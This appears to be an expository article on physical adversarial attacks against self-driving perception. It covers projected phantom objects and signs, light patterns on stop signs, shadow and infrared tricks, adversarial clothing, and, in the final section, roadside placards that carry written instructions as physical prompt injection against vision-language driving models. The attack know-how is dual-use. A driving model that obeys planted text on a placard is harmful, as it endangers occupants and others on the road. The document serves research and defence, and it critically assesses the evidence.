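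The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had nothing solid to detect where the phantom appeared. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla's software followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusted the camera when the sensors disagreed. That policy is reasonable because a car that ignored every object only its camera detected would sometimes hit real obstacles. Lidar would give a car stronger evidence that an image is flat. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over.

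These results apply to 2020 hardware and software. They show that a picture could make a production car brake or change course, but not how often a 2026 model would react this way.

### A speed limit projected from a drone

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues tested which projected signs the Mobileye unit would accept. They projected speed limit signs onto a white screen and drove a car fitted with the unit towards the screen at about 25 km/h. The unit missed signs less than 16 centimetres across but read larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away.

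Colour made no difference, and the unit accepted a black and white sign, but it rejected all seven altered outlines, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star. The researchers also projected 21 unusual speed limits, and the unit displayed a limit for six of them. It read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, so it seems to have matched each picture to a sign it could already recognise. The unit could read an image that lasted 100 milliseconds, slightly less than in the billboard tests.

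The team then mounted a portable projector on a drone and projected a sign onto a building near the moving car. The unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30. Because the unit only informs the driver, the car would have sped up only if the driver had believed the display.

To test the effect of daylight, the researchers made 20 drives in each hour of the day. The unit accepted some projected signs at all hours, but the success rate was highest in the evening and at night.

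### How bright a projection has to be

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on each square metre of a surface. Its unit, the lux, equals one lumen per square metre. A projector that emits $\Phi$ lumens and spreads them evenly over an area $A$ therefore adds

$$E_{\text{projector}} = \frac{\Phi}{A}$$

A 2,000-lumen projector, which is typical of an office, adds 2,000 lux to one square metre. Whether the picture shows up depends on how that compares with the light already there. The lit part of a white surface is brighter than the unlit part by the ratio

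$$\frac{E_{\text{ambient}} + E_{\text{projector}}}{E_{\text{ambient}}}$$

The table gives this ratio for 2,000 lux of projected light and some typical levels of ambient light.

| Conditions | Ambient light | Lit part compared with unlit part |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny afternoon | 25,000 lux | 1.08 times as bright |
| Office | 500 lux | 5 times as bright |
| Sunrise or sunset on a clear day | 400 lux | 6 times as bright |
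| Street lamps | 20 lux | 101 times as bright |

An 8% difference in brightness is hard to see on a real surface with its own marks and shadows, though the same picture is obvious under street lamps. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) uses a lower figure for a sunny day, about 18,000 lux, which raises the difference only to 11%. Doubling the brightness of one square metre in that light would take an 18,000-lumen projector, the kind used at large public events.

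A smaller picture is easier to make bright. If the same 2,000 lumens fall on a quarter of a square metre, they add 8,000 lux. This may be why small signs on a white screen still fooled the Mobileye unit in the daytime. A life-size pedestrian projected on dark asphalt is much harder to make bright, because the light covers more area and the asphalt absorbs most of it.

These limits don't apply to a phantom shown on a digital billboard, because the screen emits its own light and is bright enough to read in the sun.

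### SLAP: projecting a pattern onto a stop sign

A projector can also change how a real object looks. Lovisotto and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse developed SLAP (Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations), which projects light onto a stop sign to make detectors miss it. Like the sticker attacks, it alters the sign's appearance, but an attacker could switch it on for one car and off for the next.

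Projected colours are harder to predict than printed ones. A projector can only add light, so it can't make any part of the sign darker than it already is. The result also depends on the sign's own colour. Red paint reflects mostly red light, so a blue beam that turns the white lettering blue has little effect on the red background. Ambient light, the projector's distance and the camera's exposure also affect the result.

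Instead of calculating all these effects separately, the researchers measured their combined result. They projected 27 plain colours onto the sign one after another and recorded what a camera captured. They then trained a small neural network, $\mathcal{P}$, to predict the captured colour from two inputs, the sign's original colour and the projected colour. With this network in place of the printability score used for stickers, the search looks for the projected image $w$ that solves

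$$\min_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T,\;m\sim M}\, J\big(f(t + m\cdot\mathcal{P}(x,w))\big) \;+\; \lambda\lVert \mathcal{P}(x,w)-x\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of the plain sign, and $\mathcal{P}(x,w)$ is the predicted picture of the sign with the projection on it. The software randomly changes that picture's size and angle ($m$), places it in a road scene $t$, and runs the scene through the target model $f$. For a detector, $J$ is the sum of the stop-sign scores in all boxes. The term weighted by $\lambda$ penalises large changes to the sign. $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur.

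The researchers tested four models indoors, with the camera up to 12 metres from a real stop sign. Two were detectors, and two were the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers in 2017. As in that study, the classifiers received only an image cropped to the sign. The projector added about 800 lux to the sign. The table shows how often each model missed the sign, and its second column gives the result of the brightness formula for the sign's white parts.

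| Ambient light | Lit white compared with unlit | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | Classifier, German signs | Classifier, US signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 times | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack almost always succeeded in dim light but failed against most models at 600 lux, which is slightly brighter than an office. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that an attack would need light below about 400 lux, as on a dark overcast day or near sunrise or sunset. Mask R-CNN was the most resistant model and sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took up to 14 times as long as YOLO v3 to process an image.

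How well the patterns transferred to other models also depended on the light. At 120 lux, patterns computed on Mask R-CNN made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 98.7% of frames. Patterns computed on either detector made Google's commercial image-recognition service miss it in every frame tested, all taken from within 6 metres. At 600 lux, the Google service's miss rates fell to 16.7% and 23.7%.

In an outdoor test shortly before sunset, a car approached the sign at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors failed in more than 77% of frames. The researchers reused the indoor patterns, so an attacker could prepare several in advance for different light levels. But the measurements began 18 metres from the sign, and a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even if it brakes hard. The test therefore covered very little of the distance in which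 such a car would have to detect the sign in time to stop.

The projector stood about 2 metres from the sign in these tests. The researchers calculated that a 5,000-lumen projector with a suitable lens could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and a 12,000-lumen one from 13 metres.

Daylight is the main obstacle to SLAP, and full-beam headlights would also weaken the projection. At 120 lux, training the classifiers on adversarial examples cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20% on the German-sign classifier and to 0.06% on the US one, and lowered each classifier's ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers didn't test an attacker who had adapted to the retrained classifiers, and they didn't retrain the detectors.

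### Sunlight and shadow on the road

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) presents an attack that uses sunlight, so it works better on bright days. The attacker cuts two long slots in a canopy or panel and sets it up beside the road. The panel casts a shadow on the road, and sunlight through the slots leaves two bright stripes inside the shadow. Lane detectors can mistake these stripes, which the researchers call negative shadows, for painted lines.

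The reason is that the brightness of a point in an image depends on both the light that falls on it and the share of that light the surface reflects:

$$\text{brightness} = \text{illumination} \times \text{reflectance}$$

Suppose that asphalt reflects 10% of the light and white paint reflects 50%, and that the shaded road receives 20% of full sunlight. White paint in the shade then has a brightness of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the same as asphalt in full sun (1 × 0.1 = 0.10). A sunlit stripe of asphalt inside the shadow therefore looks the same as a painted line to a camera that records only brightness.

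Many lane-detection systems first try to remove shadows from the image, because shadows can break up real lane lines. According to the researchers, this step relies too much on brightness. It corrects dark areas but tends to preserve a bright stripe inside a shadow, and the stripe has the shape and contrast of a lane line.

The researchers used a genetic algorithm to choose the width, length, position and angle of the stripes. The algorithm generates many candidates, keeps the best half, and combines and varies them to produce the next set. It needs only the output of the lane detectors, not their internal parameters. Each candidate's score was

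$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\gamma} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\delta}$$

where $\overline{\gamma}$ is the average share of the stripe that three lane detectors marked as a lane line, and $\overline{\delta}$ is the share of the three detectors that were fooled. The stripes that fooled all three were about as wide as real lane lines, nearly parallel to them, and more than 10 metres long.

In simulations with the openpilot driver-assistance system, it took two parallel false stripes to make a car leave its lane. With only one stripe, the software misread it but then steered by the kerb or the real markings. Two stripes gave it a complete false lane to follow. The researchers simulated a missed left turn, a drift into oncoming traffic and a drift off the road, at speeds from 10 to 60 mph. Longer stripes worked better, especially at high speed, and stripes 35 metres long succeeded in 93% of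 cases on average.

They also tested a Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, on a miniature road 1.65 metres long. With the stripes lit at about 40 lux, the device moved 63.5 centimetres before it misread them. At 757 lux, it moved only about 10 centimetres.

Finally, they fitted the device to a Honda Civic and drove it through real sunlit stripes in a closed area. The car followed the false lane into cardboard barriers. Few of the attacks in this field have moved a real car off its course, but this test was easier for the attacker than a public road would be. The real lane lines were 1.6 metres apart, narrower than the Civic, which is about 1.8 metres wide. A lane detector might track a full-width lane more reliably.

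The attack also depends on the sun. Heavy cloud removes the stripes, and in clear weather they move as the sun does. If a panel is 10 metres above the ground and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the panel's shadow falls 10 metres away. By the time the sun has dropped to 40 degrees, which takes at least 20 minutes, the shadow falls 11.9 metres away. That shift of nearly 2 metres is more than half the width of a typical lane, so the attacker would have to keep moving the panel.

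Among the defences tested, tracking lane lines over several frames worked best and rejected 58.5% to 68% of the false lines. Blurring the image or adding noise did almost nothing. A detailed map would also give the car the lane's correct position. The stripes may not alert a driver, since most people who watched simulated drives did not report them.

### Infrared light

People can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres. The silicon sensors in ordinary cameras also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres, and typically record it as red, purple or magenta. Many cameras have a filter that blocks infrared to keep colours natural, but manufacturers may leave it out to improve night vision. If a car's cameras have no such filter, an attacker can use infrared light to make a bright shape appear in the image without anyone at the roadside seeing it.

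Some earlier infrared attacks reflected a laser beam off the sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) presented a display made of low-power infrared LEDs on a spinning arm. The arm turns so fast that a camera records a solid disc of light, while a person sees an almost transparent blur in front of the sign. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it off remotely.

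For the camera to capture the whole disc, its exposure must last at least one full turn:

$$t_{\text{exposure}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{f_{\text{rotation}}}$$

where $f_{\text{rotation}}$ is the number of turns per second. An arm that turns 50 times a second needs an exposure of 20 milliseconds. Cameras shorten their exposures as the light increases. The webcam that Lovisotto and colleagues used, for example, chose 25 milliseconds at 180 lux and 12 milliseconds at 440 lux, so it would have captured the full disc only at the lower level. The display is therefore an attack for dusk, night and dim indoor spaces.

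Kühr and colleagues chose the display's position by simulation. They overlaid pictures of the disc at many points on a photograph of the sign, varied the size, angle and brightness at random, and counted how often a classifier misclassified the sign. They then mounted a real 30-centimetre-wide display in front of two signs and filmed them with a camera that had no infrared filter.

With a full disc of light on a stop sign, one classifier, ResNet-50, was wrong in every frame from 5 to 20 metres away. Another, ConvNeXt small, was wrong in 41% of frames at 5 metres and in all frames from 10 metres onwards. On a German 30 km/h sign, both models were wrong in less than 5% of frames at 5 metres but in at least 56% at the longer distances. The models nearly always read the signs correctly when the display was spinning with its LEDs off, so the errors came from the light rather than the hardware.

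When the researchers moved the disc to a spot that had scored poorly in simulation, ResNet-50's error rate on the stop sign fell to about 1% at 5 metres and 5% at 10 metres, but it was still 100% at 20 metres.

Most of the models were classifiers, but the researchers also tested two detectors on the stop sign. YOLO11 found the sign in every frame at 5 metres and in none at 15 or 20 metres. Faster R-CNN found it in every frame at all four distances when the display showed a full disc, though a different pattern fooled it at 20 metres.

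In a moving test in an indoor car park, the researchers attached a smaller display to the 30 km/h sign and drove towards it from 30 metres away at up to 10 km/h. Across five runs and seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. These results cover only the classifiers, since no driving software acted on the images.

When Kühr and colleagues added an infrared filter to the same type of camera, the two main classifiers went from misreading every image to reading every image correctly. The risk on the road therefore depends largely on which cars have cameras without the filter, but Kühr and colleagues did not test any production vehicles. Manufacturers that left the filter out to improve night vision would lose some of that benefit by adding it.

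### Fluorescent ink and flicker

An attacker could draw a pattern on a sign in advance with fluorescent ink, which can be almost colourless in ordinary light, and shine an ultraviolet lamp at it as a car approaches. The ink absorbs the ultraviolet, which people can't see, and gives off visible light, so the pattern would become visible to both people and the car's camera. An ultraviolet filter on the lens would not block the glow, because it is visible light, but strong daylight would drown it out.

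Most cameras record an image one row of pixels at a time, an arrangement called a rolling shutter, and attacks with flickering light exploit this. Suppose a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to record 1,000 rows while a lamp switches on and off 500 times a second. The light looks steady to a person, but the lamp completes ten cycles during the image, so the camera records ten bright bands and ten dark ones, each about 50 rows high.

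*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which flickering light added adversarial stripes to an image, made objects disappear from a model's output, or imitated traffic-light signals. The stripes are clear only if each row's exposure is shorter than one flicker cycle, which is 2 milliseconds for a lamp that flickers 500 times a second. With a longer exposure, every row collects both light and dark phases and the stripes fade. Bright surroundings shorten the exposure but also overpower the lamp. A sensor that exposes all its rows at once records no stripes.

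### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

Domeke and colleagues' own attack, published in September 2026, targets a later step in the camera's processing. A road scene can contain both deep shadow and glaring light, and no single exposure suits both. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures supply detail in the bright areas, and long ones in the dark areas.

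Merging works only if the lighting stays the same across the exposures. Domeke and colleagues cite exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds for a commercial sensor. Suppose a camera uses these timings and a lamp gives a 1-millisecond pulse every 10 milliseconds. The long exposure catches five pulses, so the lamp is on for 10% of it. The middle exposure catches one pulse or none, so the lamp is on for up to 16% of it. The short exposure usually misses the lamp but may fall wholly within a pulse. The merging software is designed for images that differ only in exposure time, but these also differ in lighting. The merged image can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the manufacturer's software.

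The attacker doesn't need to synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera. Domeke and colleagues tested seven general-purpose cameras in dim light, with the lamp 2 metres away, and compared pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness. Under pulsed light, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker. The Wyze camera also switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with pulsed light, but in none of the trials with steady or randomly flashing light.

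Other cameras mostly produced brighter images, or lost detail in only part of the picture. One camera that wasn't using HDR still produced frames at least 50% darker in 27% of cases, though very few were 80% darker or more. HDR merging therefore can't account for every effect of pulsed light in the tests.

The eighth camera was the Comma 3X, tested in a parked car with the lamp 3 metres directly in front of it. The area of the image around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 90.8%. But a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around the lamp. Openpilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither under pulsed light.

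This is weaker evidence than the Shadow Attack's test with a moving Civic, because the car was parked and the researchers could see only openpilot's display, not what its software had detected or planned. In this test, they also compared pulsed light only with no light, so a steady lamp of the same strength, pointed straight at the camera from 3 metres, might have blanked the display too.

Daylight nearly eliminates the effect. In simulations with the lamp 4 metres away, the strongest setting darkened the image by 80% at night but changed its brightness by only 3.5% in the daytime. The effect also dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and when the lamp pointed away from the camera. A car travelling at 30 mph would cover those 10 metres in three-quarters of a second.

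Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, and Domeke and colleagues don't expect the attack to work on them. For other cameras, they propose comparing the exposures before merging them and discarding any that is inconsistent with the others. In a simulation that corrupted only the longest of three exposures, this method detected all 756 cases and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. Their unoptimised version added 109 milliseconds per image, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, so a car would need a much faster version built into the camera.

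## Clothing that hides a pedestrian or imitates a sign

Adversarial clothing is meant either to hide its wearer from a detector or to make a car mistake the wearer for a stop sign. Most of the research is about hiding, usually from surveillance cameras rather than cars.

### Why cloth is harder than a flat sign

A stop sign is rigid, so the positions of a few points on it determine how the rest will look from any angle. A shirt folds, which hides some parts of a pattern and squeezes others together. With every step, the folds change and the wearer's arms cover different areas. The camera may also see the person from behind, which makes a pattern on the chest useless.

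Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, published in final form in 2020, were the first to include folds in the design of a pattern. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a moving person wearing it, and had software find the corners of the squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames showed how the cloth had moved. They then described the movement with a thin plate spline, a formula for smoothly bending a flat sheet:

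$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U\big(\lVert \hat p_i - p\rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

Here $\Delta(p)$ is how far the point $p$, with coordinates $\phi$ and $\psi$, moves in one direction. The software uses one formula for horizontal movement and another for vertical. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum adds local bends, which depend on the distance from $p$ to each of the $n$ checkerboard corners $\hat p_i$. The software sets $a$ and $c$ so that the formula reproduces the measured movement of the corners.

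Xu and colleagues computed the pattern with expectation over transformation, the method behind most adversarial signs, and added bends in the cloth to the usual random changes in size, angle and lighting. They minimized a loss equal to the highest "person" score in any of the detector's boxes.

The T-shirt had a success rate of 74% on digital images and 57% in physical tests against YOLO v2, a detector that was already dated. An earlier pattern, designed for flat cardboard, had a success rate of only 18% when printed on a T-shirt, so modelling the folds clearly helped. Companies were selling such shirts to protesters, but Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* warned the protesters that they would probably still be detected.

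### Outfits that work over a whole walk

A detector may spot the wearer if a pattern fails in a few frames, even if the pattern works on average. Zhou, Chan and colleagues therefore optimised a shirt, trousers and hat together over complete walks (*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, 2025). They started from photographs of Southeast Asian-style garments so that the patterns would still look like ordinary clothes.

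A simulator dressed a walking 3D figure in the garments and calculated how the cloth swung and creased, with fabrics that ranged from light and soft to heavy and stiff. The software rendered each walk from a random direction and adjusted the pattern to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t} w_t\,L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

$L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence that there is a person in frame $t$. The weights $w_t$ give more influence to frames in which the detector is more confident, and $\gamma$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 2, controls how much more. If a walk has only two frames, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, so the software works mainly on the first frame, where the attack is failing.

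Zhou and colleagues made the clothes and filmed a person walking in them, indoors and outdoors. On average, YOLO v3 missed the wearer or put the box in the wrong place in 86.2% of frames. It failed in every frame of 19 of the 48 videos (39.6%). Without the weighting, it still failed in 71.3% of frames, but it failed in every frame of only two videos. Without the hat, it failed in only 61.7% of frames, probably because detectors rely heavily on the head to find a person.

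The patterns worked fairly well on four detectors that the researchers hadn't used to compute them. Success rates for the real clothes ranged from 62.8% of frames on Deformable DETR to 84.1% on YOLOv8.

But the cameras were 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground, started about 3 metres from the wearer, and looked down at roughly 65 degrees, which is typical of a security camera. A car's camera sees a pedestrian 15 metres away almost level. Camera height can determine whether such an attack works. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an older camouflage outfit that had worked near eye level in its designers' tests succeeded in only 21% of frames from 40 degrees above. They didn't simulate any lower angle, so it is unclear from their results whether their own outfit would work against a camera at windscreen height.

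Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested clothing in scenes closer to a car's view. They built a camouflage pattern for a shirt and trousers from 76 small square tiles. Their software adjusted the shapes on each tile and chose which tile to put where at the same time, with an extra term in the loss that favoured neighbouring tiles whose edges matched. They tested the pattern on a realistic 3D model of a person, placed in street scenes from a self-driving research dataset.

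In these digital tests, the outfit hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. It worked from the front, side and back, and from 5 to 30 degrees above. The researchers then made the clothes, which succeeded in more than 90% of cases from most directions. They also tested whether patterns computed on one detector worked on others, using ten detectors that included recent ones such as YOLOv13 and YOLO26. A pattern computed on YOLOv8, for example, succeeded in 97.2% of cases on FCOS but 63.2% on YOLO26.

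Much of this success seems to come from covering the whole body. When the researchers repeated an older patch, T-SEA, all over the clothes, its success rate on YOLOv5 rose from 41.2% to 94.6%. The rate for another, AdvReal, rose from 72.5% to 97.2%, nearly matching the new outfit. The tiles mainly add a pattern that passes for ordinary camouflage.

Distance is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to fool a car. In the digital tests, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. The detector also missed more people in random, non-adversarial camouflage at the longer distance (32.2%, up from 16.8%), so the adversarial pattern's own contribution fell from about 79 percentage points to about 29. The longest distance tested was also well short of the roughly 15 metres a car needs to stop from 30 mph.

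### From person detectors to cars

Other recent garments have much the same limits. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers designed to hide soldiers from drones. The team filmed the wearer from a drone, and tested the pattern digitally on eight detectors and the real clothes on five. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites missed pedestrians in autonomous driving as a motivation, but it too measures success on detectors. Defences may not stop such clothing, since in 2025 Zhang, Hu and colleagues got a single outfit past several of the nine defences they tested.

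All of these tests used only a camera and a person detector, not a driving system. In a car, tracking or lidar might still find the pedestrian.

One earlier experiment did include a driving system, though only in simulation. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Tong Wang and colleagues on Transfuser, an end-to-end driving agent. A patch on a pedestrian's clothing was meant to make the simulated car speed up until it hit the person. But the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which gave the camera a much larger and steadier view of the patch than it would get if someone stepped off the kerb.

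### Who would wear hiding clothes near traffic?

If clothing hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, the wearer is the person most likely to be hurt. To harm someone else with it, an attacker would have to get the victim to wear the clothes and then cross in front of a car that the pattern happened to fool.

People do have reasons to hide from surveillance cameras, however. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Bill Swearingen presented a pattern designed to defeat surveillance software. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and driven the car past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read number plates, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Swearingen said that the test had proved the pattern worked and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms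 he had tried. His stated aim was privacy, and he had felt uneasy about cameras at a protest the year before.

The wrap targeted surveillance cameras, and Swearingen did not report testing it on a driving system. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* said his material gave little technical explanation, so it is hard to judge how far the result would extend to other software.

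The project's Kickstarter page also showed a T-shirt. An accident is therefore a more plausible danger than a deliberate attack. Someone dressed to avoid surveillance could cross the road in front of a car whose detector has the same weakness. A vehicle that relied on cameras alone could also run into a wrapped car ahead of it. Nobody has measured how likely either accident is, but the clothing's poor results at longer distances suggest that a car would often detect the person in time.

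Clothing that imitates a sign is less dangerous to its wearer than clothing that hides a pedestrian, because the wearer can stay on the pavement and the clothing is meant to make the car stop.

### Two pedestrians and a split flower

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to stop a simulated car with a stop-sign pattern hidden in a picture of a red camellia. They chose the flower because its colour and shape already resembled a stop sign, and an earlier attempt with a mountain scene had worked poorly. They computed the pattern on YOLOv5, with a loss term that kept the picture close to the original flower. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 32.6% of test images with the patterned flower and 0.7% with the ordinary one.

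The driving tests took place in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, at a junction from which the researchers had removed the stop sign. Simlingo, an agent that uses only cameras, drove the car. Its language model interprets the scene and produces text, which the system turns into driving commands. The researchers chose it because it was the only one of the 27 available agents that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none.

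The patterned flower stopped the car when it replaced the face of a real stop sign, and when the researchers enlarged a pedestrian until the flower was as big as a sign. On a normal-sized T-shirt, it was too small to work. The researchers therefore split the picture between two pedestrians, one standing slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position and looked like one larger flower.

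The pedestrians stood still in some runs and in others walked along the pavement towards the junction at about the car's speed. Walking kept the flower in view for longer but required the car to drive slowly. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times and counted a success only if the car stopped completely while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign.

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, whether walking or standing, and neither did two standing pedestrians. Two walking pedestrians with the full pattern stopped it in five of ten runs. The table gives the results for two walking pedestrians, including the average number of times per run that Simlingo reported a stop sign or a pedestrian.

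| What the two walkers wore | Stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports | Pedestrian reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shirts | 1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary flower, both halves | 3 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary flower, left half only | 3 | 17.1 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary flower, right half only | 2 | 19.8 | 8.7 |
| Patterned flower, both halves | 5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Patterned flower, left half only | 3 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
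| Patterned flower, right half only | 2 | 20.2 | 7.1 |

The ordinary flower is the most important control, and it caused three stops, compared with five for the pattern. If the shirts made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 65% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.65). For the pattern's five stops against the single stop with plain shirts, the figure is about 14% (p ≈ 0.14). Researchers usually want less than 5% to call a difference significant, so these runs don't establish that the pattern itself had any effect on the car.

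Ten runs were too few to tell whether the shirts' rates differed. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, it would take roughly 100 runs with each shirt to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The other results also give little evidence that the pattern mattered. Across the full picture and the separate halves, the patterned flower caused 10 stops in 30 runs and the ordinary flower caused 8 in 30. With the full picture, Simlingo reported slightly more stop signs for the ordinary flower than for the patterned one in all four settings, with one pedestrian or two, walking or standing. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the attack transferred from YOLOv5 to Simlingo, but it seems more likely that the pattern mainly affected YOLOv5 and that Simlingo was reacting to the large red flower itself.

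The flower appears to have misled Simlingo. The model reported a stop sign 23 times per run when two walkers wore the ordinary flower, compared with 13 times when they wore plain shirts. Some of these reports were unrelated to clothing, since the model also reported a stop sign about six times per run at the same junction when nobody was there.

The evidence that movement matters is much stronger. Across all the shirts, two people walking stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs, while two people standing still never stopped it in 70. The model reported more stop signs when the people stood still, so a lack of detections can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the walkers kept the flower in view for longer, so the car slowed earlier and was more likely to stop completely at the junction.

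### The stop-sign T-shirt and the Waymo cars

An ordinary picture of a stop sign on a T-shirt can make a self-driving car stop. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore such a shirt and showed it to passing Waymo robotaxis. In the first videos he stood near the edge of the road, and the cars stopped. They drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt, according to Mulach in *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*.

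Some viewers objected that the cars were reacting to a pedestrian. Carscoops describes Carr emerging from behind parked cars, and a careful driver might stop for anyone who did that. So he repeated the test from the pavement, and the cars stopped in three of four attempts. Results at night were mixed.

The second test weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a car may also slow down for someone who stands at the kerb and seems about to cross. Waymo's cars don't always do so. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the cars often failed to yield to a journalist at a marked crossing in San Francisco, although that was a different city and a different situation.

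The videos lack the control used in the simulated study, in which the same person stands in the same places in a plain shirt. Even with that control, four attempts would have been too few. If a plain shirt had stopped none of four cars, the comparison with three out of four would still give p ≈ 0.14. The best evidence that the shirt mattered is that cars drove on when Carr hid it, although covering a shirt can also involve turning or stepping back.

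Carr guessed that the cars took him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. This is plausible, since Waymo said it trains its software to respond to such workers, in a statement about another incident quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*. If he was right, the software recognised the stop sign but did not detect that it was printed on clothing. Making the cars ignore all signs that people carry would also make them drive past real workers holding stop signs at roadworks. Waymo did not immediately reply to Carscoops, and without its records nobody outside the company can tell what the cars detected.

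No one was hurt, and OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the episode as a hazard because it could plausibly have led to harm. People can also stop a robotaxi just by standing in its way. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes how two men in San Francisco trapped a passenger like this.

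## Signs that give written instructions to vision-language driving models

A placard aimed at a vision-language model can carry a written instruction, so it doesn't have to resemble a stop sign, as the flower in the two-pedestrian test did. Such a placard is a physical form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page.

### From an image to a driving action

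A vision-language model converts camera images and text into the same numerical form, then processes them together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, the main study of written attacks on driving models, write this as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I_1,\dots,I_N),\; f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $I_1$ to $I_N$ are the images, and $p$ is a text prompt, such as a question about what the car should do. The vision encoder $f_v$ converts the images and the tokenizer $f_t$ converts the prompt into inputs for the language model $f_l$, which produces the answer $y$.

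DriveLM, a research driving system, takes three images from the front of the car and three from the rear. Its vision-language model answers a chain of questions about what is ahead and what other road users will do, and the system uses the answers to choose an action such as braking or turning left. Newer vision-language-action (VLA) models output the car's path themselves. Li Auto's MindVLA, for example, generates action tokens (units of code that represent the surroundings and the driving behaviour), which a diffusion model refines into a path, according to SMM's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA*.

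Vision-language driving models need to read. Vanhoucke's example, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, is working out whether a car may park in a particular spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday. But the model processes the words on a stranger's placard with the same encoder as those on an official sign, and nothing in the image proves who put them there. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the result "trust boundary confusion". The same written direction to turn right could guide a car around a roadblock, point to a car park or send it off a cliff.

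Models can also give text too much weight. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an early finding that CLIP, an image-and-text model, identified an object as whatever was handwritten on its label. In a later test of 99 vision-language models, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

### Words compared with computed patterns

A written instruction works through its meaning, which any model that reads the language can understand. A computed pattern can work poorly on models other than the one it was computed on, as Chang and colleagues found in tests on an image-editing system. Faint digital noise computed on Qwen2.5-VL made that model follow the attacker's instruction in up to 94% of cases, but the rate was at most 14% on InternVL3 and about 1% on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

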